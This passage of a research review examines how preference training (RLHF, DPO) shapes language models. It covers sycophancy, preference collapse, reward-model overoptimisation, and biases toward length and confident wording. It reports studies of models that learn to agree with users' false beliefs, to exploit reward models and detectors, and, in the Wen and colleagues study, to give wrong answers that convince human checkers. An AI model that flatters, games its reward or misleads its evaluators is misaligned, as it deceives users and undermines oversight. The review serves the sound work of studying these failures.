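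Choices also predict rewards less reliably when they don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-response case in which the statistic is 0.316 but the fitted reward is 0.066 higher for correction. They also prove that the statistic gives the right sign if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

Annotators may favor replies that agree with the user because those replies seem more supportive, even if the annotators don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the user's misconception and choose the reply that matches it. If the second reason matters much, the leaning should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, ratings from a chatbot's users would show more of this leaning than ratings from hired annotators,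 since users judge answers to their own questions.

### Measuring the gap in public reward models

To see how often rewards favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from SycophancyEval, an existing test set. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses from a model instructed to support the user's view and 64 from the same model instructed to put accuracy first. They scored the responses with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

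The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, which is evidence against the claim that training on comparisons must always reward agreement.

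*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because annotators can't fully express in a comparison the difference between a better answer and a merely more agreeable one. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the leaning toward agreeable answers does persist even with unlimited data. But it persists because the annotators themselves have that leaning, and different annotators or guidelines could change the choices.

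They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They took a separate instruction-tuned model, sampled N responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As N rose, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some pattern like this was to be expected, since the same reward model was used to measure the gap and pick the responses. The result is still informative because the gap was measured on responses written to instructions, and it also held for a different model answering without those instructions.

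The instruction-tuned model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before it. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because Shapira and colleagues compared two public checkpoints instead of training a model against the reward models whose gaps they had measured.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. A model told to support the user may write in a warmer or more confident style, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have scored the style rather than the agreement. Some prompts fit the definition of sycophancy poorly, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The theory assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Commercial developers also often use larger private reward models than the ones tested.

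### A penalty on agreement

As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The penalty that produces it is

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

In the toy example at β = 1, m₁ is 2.718 and m₀ is 1.401, so λ is 0.66. Subtracting λ from C's reward brings C back to exactly 30 percent. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the warm correction rises from 30 to 39 percent and the curt one from 22 to 29 percent.

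Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction. The correction guarantees only that sycophancy doesn't increase, so C keeps the 30 percent it had before. Developers would also need to know which prompts contain a false belief and have a way to detect agreement. If the detector makes systematic errors, a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them, for example by agreeing through selective framing. Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the practical version uses one λ for all false-belief prompts.

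### What happens to a 60/40 split

Preference training can amplify evaluators' leanings, and sycophancy is one example. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, the reference model outputs coffee and tea equally often, and 60 percent of evaluators prefer coffee. The reward difference is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The optimal odds of coffee are the reference odds times (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). The table gives the resulting percentage of coffee answers for three reference models.

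| β | Reference 50% coffee | Reference 80% coffee | Reference 20% coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 83 | 23 |
| 1 | 60 | 86 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 90 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 99.6 | 94 |

A policy that starts at 50/50 matches the evaluators' split at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO work, its split is 98 to 2. If demonstrations suggest coffee 60 percent of the time, the optimum for instruction tuning is also 60 percent, and there is no β to sharpen the split. The table also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF under the conditions given earlier.

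The two stages can also compound the same leaning. If the demonstrators and the evaluators both favour coffee 60/40, instruction tuning produces a 60/40 reference model, and preference training at β = 1 then moves it to 69/31.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme version as preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper shows that the RLHF optimum matches evaluators' preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all valid responses equal probability, which no real language model does. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent the distortion, because the objective itself causes it. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't change the optimum.

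How close real models come to 98/2 also depends on the scale of the rewards. Xiao and colleagues note that learned rewards are often inaccurate, and that β can then act as a calibration. If a reward model learned reward differences only a tenth as large as the true ones, β = 0.1 would give exactly the evaluators' split.

Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, since a longer response is usually much less likely, whatever opinion it expresses. People can also word one opinion in many ways, so a lopsided split between two responses doesn't by itself show that a model has dropped a minority view.

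Sharpening can be useful. If 60 percent of evaluators recognise the correct answer to a factual question, users are better off with a model that gives it 98 percent of the time. Losing minority preferences matters for questions of taste or values, or when the majority is wrong. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80.

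The optimum still preserves the ratio between the probabilities of responses with equal rewards, as it did for B and C in the toy example. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network may not. When a network can't represent the ideal optimum, a small β favours the achievable policy with the highest reward, and such policies tend to concentrate on a few good outputs. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

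### One reward for evaluators who differ

A split such as 60/40 also doesn't show who the evaluators are or how much they care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, including who the evaluators are and the guidelines they were given.

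In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80 percent and lose 1 unit of benefit from an answer that mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning it is 1.2 units. But a comparison records only which answer a customer chose, so the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20 percent of comparisons. If the model initially gave both answers equally often, then after RLHF it would mention the grant 20 percent of the time at β = 1 and about once in a million times at β = 0.1.

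Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on every pair, a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking matches average benefit if the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every response. In general the two can differ, and no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking evaluators to score how much they benefit would recover it in principle, but a small group with extreme preferences could then dominate. Borda count also gives evaluators a reason to misreport, since they can help their favorite answer win by marking down its closest rival, even if that rival is their true second choice.

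Differences in guidelines cause similar trouble. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and developers often train one reward model on both. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this data on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 3.7 percent of these prompts, compared with 52.4 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 percent for one trained on both. The combined model's input didn't indicate which guideline should apply.

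### Remedies and what they cost

A larger β is the simplest remedy for collapse, but it also limits what the model learns. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the KL penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy. How much the penalty limits learning varies by task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with β = 0.3 on one set of checkable problems kept most of its variety and solved 82.5 percent of them within eight attempts. On another set, with the same β, it solved 20.7 percent, compared with 81.6 percent for a method that replays verified solutions. Programs supplied the rewards in these experiments, so the tradeoff may differ for human preferences.

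IPO, an alternative to DPO, amplifies the majority preference less at β = 0.1. With a 50/50 reference model and evaluators split 60/40, its optimum is 73/27, compared with 98/2 for DPO. At β = 1, IPO's optimum is about 52/48, a smaller majority than the evaluators' own.

Xiao and colleagues propose removing the reference model from the penalty. Their preference matching objective replaces the KL term with −log π(y|x), added to the reward. At its optimum, each response has a probability proportional to exp(r). In the toy example, B and C would each get 40 percent, whatever probabilities the reference model gave them. The method removes the advantage C got from the reference model but keeps any leaning in the reward.

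Without a reference model, however, nothing keeps the policy's output close to natural language. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's output (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. One sample from Llama-2-7B was mostly the word "thank" repeated. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keep a KL-style penalty for the rest. In Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the best version cut the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. The average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy, their measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to protect diverse answers.

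Siththaranjan and colleagues instead change the reward model so that it outputs a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range indicates that evaluators may disagree. To guard against jailbreaks, they rank responses by a score near the bottom of the range. Their best version scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1 percent for the standard combined model. Accuracy at predicting which response annotators found more helpful fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

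This kind of caution penalises any response that some evaluators dislike, including one that a minority badly needs. In the Pell Grant example, the low end of the range for the grant answer is the high-income customers' loss of 1, so the chatbot would still leave the grant out.

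## Controlled experiments: the same model with and without preference training

In theory, preference training moves a model towards whatever its evaluators favour, and the reward model's mistakes matter more the harder developers optimise against it. To test this, researchers take one model, train copies of it in different ways, and ask people or an AI judge which copy responds better. They usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer a model's response to a baseline's.

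### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained models on about 123,000 Reddit posts to imitate the short summaries the posters had written. They then fitted a reward model to human comparisons, of which they eventually collected about 65,000, and used it to train the models further with PPO. Hired annotators preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original summaries 61 percent of the time. They preferred those of an imitation-only model ten times larger to the originals 43 percent of the time.

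Part of this advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post and which annotators liked. Among the models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained model and the imitating one. After a statistical correction for length, annotators still preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the original summaries about 65 percent of the time.

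The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two kinds of data came from different people. Reddit users wrote the summaries for their own purposes, while the annotators followed detailed instructions and got regular feedback from the researchers. In a fairer test, the same annotators would have spent the same number of hours writing summaries for a model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford this.

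They also tested the effect of letting a policy move further from the imitating model that served as its reference. Using an early reward model, they trained policies with a range of KL penalties. A policy trained with β at 0.10 ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 from the reference model, and one trained with β at 0.05 ended at 19. At a divergence of 19, each token in a typical forty-token summary is on average about 1.6 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Annotators preferred the summaries produced by light optimisation. With further optimisation they liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' choices.

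Quality also peaked and then declined when Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic score for how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The peak came sooner and was much lower than with the reward model. The learned reward was therefore better than the usual automatic measure, but selecting too strongly for it could still make summaries worse.

### How far developers can push a reward model

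Measuring this rise and fall precisely takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

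Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The change in the gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β is the KL penalty here.) For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Since the divergence is d squared, the policy loses the whole gain at four times the divergence of the peak, or about 7.4 times under the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, then checked that it still held for N up to 60,000.

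The gold score's decline rules out a simple model of the proxy's errors, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and the noise both follow a bell curve. Under that model, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The proxy may instead have been especially unreliable on the kind of response that optimisation produces.

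Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold score, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more severe failure on dialogue data. When the reward model had overfitted, the penalty became ineffective, and PPO produced a policy that repeated high-reward tokens.

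Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they found the value of N at which best-of-N selection gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that N grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

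That is very slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to about 9,700 helps as much as going from 9,700 to about 257,000. The theoretical reason is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of half as many. The formula explained 99 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The formula also held when simulated annotator noise flipped about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

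These experiments concern explicit reward models, but Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall in DPO-type methods, which don't use one.

### InstructGPT: general requests

Ouyang and colleagues extended the design from summaries to requests from OpenAI's customers. Their baseline was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, instruction-tuned on contractors' demonstrations. In 73 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the output of the model that had also been trained with PPO.

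The researchers also instruction-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections that turn existing language datasets into instructions. They used about a million examples from each, compared with 13,000 prompts for their own demonstrations. Even so, the FLAN model won 30 percent of its comparisons with the baseline, and the T0 model won 27 percent. Changing the demonstrations therefore affected the contractors' choices about as much as adding PPO did. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the low win rates mainly to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering, which dominate the public datasets, made up about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

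The comparison of SFT with PPO was also uneven, because PPO used additional human judgements and about twelve times as much computation. So the 73 percent measures the value of the whole extra stage, including its data.

The researchers checked whether the model had learned only the preferences of particular contractors by hiring others who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. They agreed with each other on 77 percent of comparisons, slightly more than the original contractors did. But they came from the same vendors, and the researchers describe the test as preliminary.

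Some of what InstructGPT learned resembles what its contractors were told to reward. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated an answer that called the result impossible to predict accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

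PPO also made the model worse at some tasks the contractors weren't judging, and it fell below GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates reduced these losses and hardly changed the contractors' ratings, but the final model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. Increasing β worked less well because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the two reading scores.

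### Whether the comparisons or the better data do the work

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a model could learn as much by imitating the chosen responses and ignoring the rejected ones. On the Reddit summaries, they started from one instruction-tuned model, GPT-J, and compared DPO, PPO and further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries brought no significant improvement, while DPO did better even than best-of-N sampling.

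In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI had instruction-tuned. For each prompt, they collected five responses of varying quality, as scored by a separate reward model, and built DPO datasets from different combinations. The table shows their results for about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives a win rate from an AI judge, corrected for response length. The other columns measure general knowledge (MMLU), how well the model follows checkable instructions (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

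| Further training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best chosen over the model's own samples | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best chosen over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best chosen over second-best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
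| DPO, second-worst chosen over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Imitating the best responses raised the AlpacaEval score almost as much as DPO did. Within DPO, the quality of the chosen response mattered most. Using the second-worst response instead of the best as the chosen one lowered the score by 10.7 points, while using the second-best instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered it by only 2.9.

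Pan and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for the similarity between the second and third rows. If the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, then for small β the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately that of

(β/2) · (L_SFT + (β/2) · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref))

This is SFT on the chosen responses with a weak KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues similarly found that treating every sample from the model as a bad response adds nothing to imitation on average.

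The results favour SFT less when DPO uses fixed rejected responses, as it ordinarily does. With the same chosen responses, and the worst responses as the rejected ones, DPO beat SFT on all five benchmarks, by 5.1 points on truthfulness and about 3 on general knowledge and instruction following. Contrasting good responses with bad ones seems to improve the model, though less than the good responses themselves do.

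The difference from Rafailov and colleagues' result is probably due to the quality of the chosen responses. Most of the comparisons of Reddit summaries involved models that had only been through imitation training. The chosen summary was often the better of two attempts by such a model, so there was little to gain from copying it. Pan and colleagues' best responses were much better than what their starting model would write.

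Their SFT baseline also reflects evaluators' preferences, because a reward model picked the responses it was trained on. The loss was plain imitation, but the selection of examples carried those preferences into the policy. Developers who filter demonstrations with a reward model do much the same thing. We therefore can't tell from the label "instruction tuning" whether preference comparisons influenced a training stage.

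In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) came closer to the test that Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford by studying how best to divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. In more than 1,000 training runs, they tuned Llama and Qwen models on summaries, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. For each task, the two kinds of data were either both written by people or both synthetic.

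With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger datasets, models did better when a larger share of the examples were preference pairs. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. This supports the view that preference pairs add something that more demonstrations don't.

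These results are based on equal costs for a demonstration and a preference pair. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o and paid about $0.0023 for each synthetic demonstration in mathematics and $0.0011 for each preference label. They cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference. Synthetic preferences were about half the price of synthetic demonstrations, which would usually strengthen the case for them, but the human prices are too close to favour either.

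Using DPO without any demonstrations worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, and DPO didn't reliably teach it to work step by step in the required format. Spending less than 10 percent of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 percent. One possible reason, based on the theory, is that preference training has trouble promoting responses that the reference model almost never gives. Lowering β helped slightly, as one would expect if the penalty was limiting how far the model could move from the reference model.

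In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) also varied the starting model, testing DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks. Starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness. The methods often performed near their best with only part of the training data, but they helped little with complex reasoning.

### PPO against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or improved on PPO. Their evidence was strongest for summaries, where both methods started from the same model. For dialogue, they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

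Two larger comparisons in 2024 favoured PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that a carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue and writing code. Ivison, Wang and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained models with both methods on the same preference datasets and found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 percent in mathematics and 1.2 percent in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 percent.

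The choice of algorithm matters less than the choice of data, but the two interact. In their review of this work, Pan and colleagues report that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality, and that its performance drops more when the training responses are unlike what the model itself would write. This fits the theory, in which DPO leaves responses outside its dataset largely unconstrained.

Developers can give DPO some of the same benefit by mixing the model's own responses into the training data. When Pan and colleagues made 10 percent of the data on-policy, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. On-policy data also gave better results in Swamy and colleagues' tests on summaries, even with the DPO loss held fixed. PPO, however, depends on a good reward model, and an overfitted one can ruin the policy.

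### Unfamiliar inputs and variety

Preference training also affects how well models handle material unlike their training data. Stiennon and colleagues gave news articles to models that had only learned to summarise Reddit posts. On a seven-point scale, annotators gave the model trained on human feedback an average of 5.25 and the model trained by imitation 4.41. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.4, and its summaries were much longer.

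*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to new inputs, and its advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data. But when the researchers sampled several responses to the same prompt, those from the RLHF model were much more alike than those from the SFT model. The theory of sharpening predicts such a loss of variety. Later studies have compared successive checkpoints to investigate which training stage causes it.

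### What a win rate measures

Because the models in these experiments share a starting point, researchers can attribute a difference between them to the added training. It is harder to show that the preferred model is better, because a win rate measures agreement with an evaluator, usually of the same kind as the one whose choices trained the model. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both used hired annotators to provide the training preferences and to judge the results. A high win rate then shows that the model learned the annotators' preferences, as intended. People with other tastes, or with more time to check the answers, might choose differently.

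InstructGPT shows that training a model on evaluators' preferences doesn't always make it more truthful. Contractors preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw answers based on common misconceptions, this version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The larger InstructGPT models did improve on that test, so the contractors' preferences and truthfulness weren't generally opposed.

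In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after RLHF on questions about long texts and on programming problems. People judged whether the answers were correct, and the researchers checked those judgements against known solutions. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the model wasn't solving the tasks any better. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

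Training rewarded answers that looked right to an evaluator, so a more convincing wrong answer could earn the reward just as a correct one could, even though the researchers hadn't asked the model to deceive anyone. The people in the study had only three to ten minutes per answer, and more careful checking might have caught more errors. But annotators who label training data also work under time pressure, and a reward model fitted to their choices will repeat their consistent mistakes.

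## Audits of preference data and reward models: what evaluators reward

A win rate shows that evaluators prefer one model's responses, but not why. To find out, researchers audit the comparisons that developers train on. They label how the two responses in each pair differ, for example in length or politeness, and estimate how much each difference raises a response's chance of being chosen.

### Agreement with the user

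Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, audited 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ_i is 1 if response A shows more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' choices:

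P(A preferred to B) = σ(α_1φ_1 + … + α_23φ_23)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of the labelled features as the reward. The fitting method pulls each weight α_i towards zero unless the data support a larger value.

The regression estimates all the weights together, so the weight on agreement shows how much agreeing with the user adds when two responses are equally truthful and match on every other labelled feature. Users are often right, so a regression without the truthfulness feature would attribute to agreement choices that annotators made because the answer was correct.

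Annotators leaned somewhat towards the response that matched the user's views when truthfulness was held fixed, and towards the more truthful response when agreement was held fixed. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement was always among the strongest predictors when Sharma and colleagues left out part of the data or one of the features, though an authoritative tone sometimes predicted more. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices it wasn't trained on, compared with about 72 percent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

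A 6-point effect corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, since σ(0.24) is 0.56. If the reference model gives two responses equally often, this small preference becomes a 92 to 8 split at the RLHF optimum for β = 0.1. But if truthfulness had the same weight, the two effects would cancel whenever the more agreeable response was less truthful.

This may be why optimisation had mixed effects. Anthropic had trained the reward model behind Claude 2 partly on this data. When Sharma and colleagues used that reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the model became less likely to change its answers to fit the user's beliefs. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, its feedback on arguments became more biased towards the user's stated opinion of them.

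They also tested cases in which truth and agreement conflict directly. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared two responses. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the user. To make the agreement as persuasive as possible, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and weren't allowed to look anything up, so some of them probably just believed a false answer.

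The agreement label in the HH-RLHF audit covers users' preferences as well as their beliefs, so it includes cases where a good assistant should agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score how strongly each response challenged or endorsed it. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to users' votes on the model comparison site Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

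| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, both responses most often agreed equally. Much of the lean toward agreement in HH-RLHF occurred where agreement was reasonable, which weakens the explanation that annotators simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena fits that explanation better, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Unlike the regression, these margins don't control for length or tone, so some of the lean may come from other features of the agreeable responses.

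Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right may also lead it to agree with users who are wrong. If the model is trained on many valid claims, it may learn a general link between agreement and reward.

Demonstrations can also contain sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) identified a direction in each model's internal representations that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how far the training texts leaned in that direction. Instruction-tuning data and preference data leaned to a similar degree, except for OLMo 3, where the preference data leaned further.

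### Length

An audit can also trace a bias from the comparison data into the reward model and then into the policy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this for length, using seven-billion-parameter Llama models. The comparisons came from human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange), and synthetic dialogue pairs made by prompting a model to write a better and a worse response (RLCD).

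| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT annotators had the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length, so something in reward model training had strengthened the preference. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each pair during training and found that it learned little from most pairs. In most of the pairs it was confident about, annotators had preferred the longer response. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher.

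For the last row of the table, the researchers sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, the reward barely improved within groups, so almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by how close they were to a target length. A panel of simulated AI annotators preferred the resulting models to the instruction-tuned ones in 56, 59 and 64 percent of comparisons on the three datasets. Models trained with ordinary PPO had been preferred to the instruction-tuned ones in 58, 58 and 63 percent.

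The AI annotators' choices depended on more than length. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the instruction-tuned WebGPT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula won 56 percent with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept this model from padding its answers with repetition, so it added description instead.

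One remedy for length bias is to remove pairs from the preference data until longer and shorter responses win equally often. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the policy wrote shorter answers after PPO than before it, and AI annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO in 57 percent of comparisons. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted human choices only slightly better than chance, and on RLCD its scores were still strongly correlated with length.

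### Confident wording mistaken for accuracy

A preference for long answers may be reasonable, because they can contain more information, but a preference for confident answers is harder to defend when the confidence hides mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes from crowdworkers.

One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs, mostly from language models, while another group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more effort to notice.

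The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, and collected ratings for 1,500 more outputs. Assertive wording could change the real number of errors as well as the number people noticed, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their counts with the crowdworkers'.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the wording was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautiously worded outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer there. The cautious outputs were often shorter and made fewer factual claims that could be wrong.

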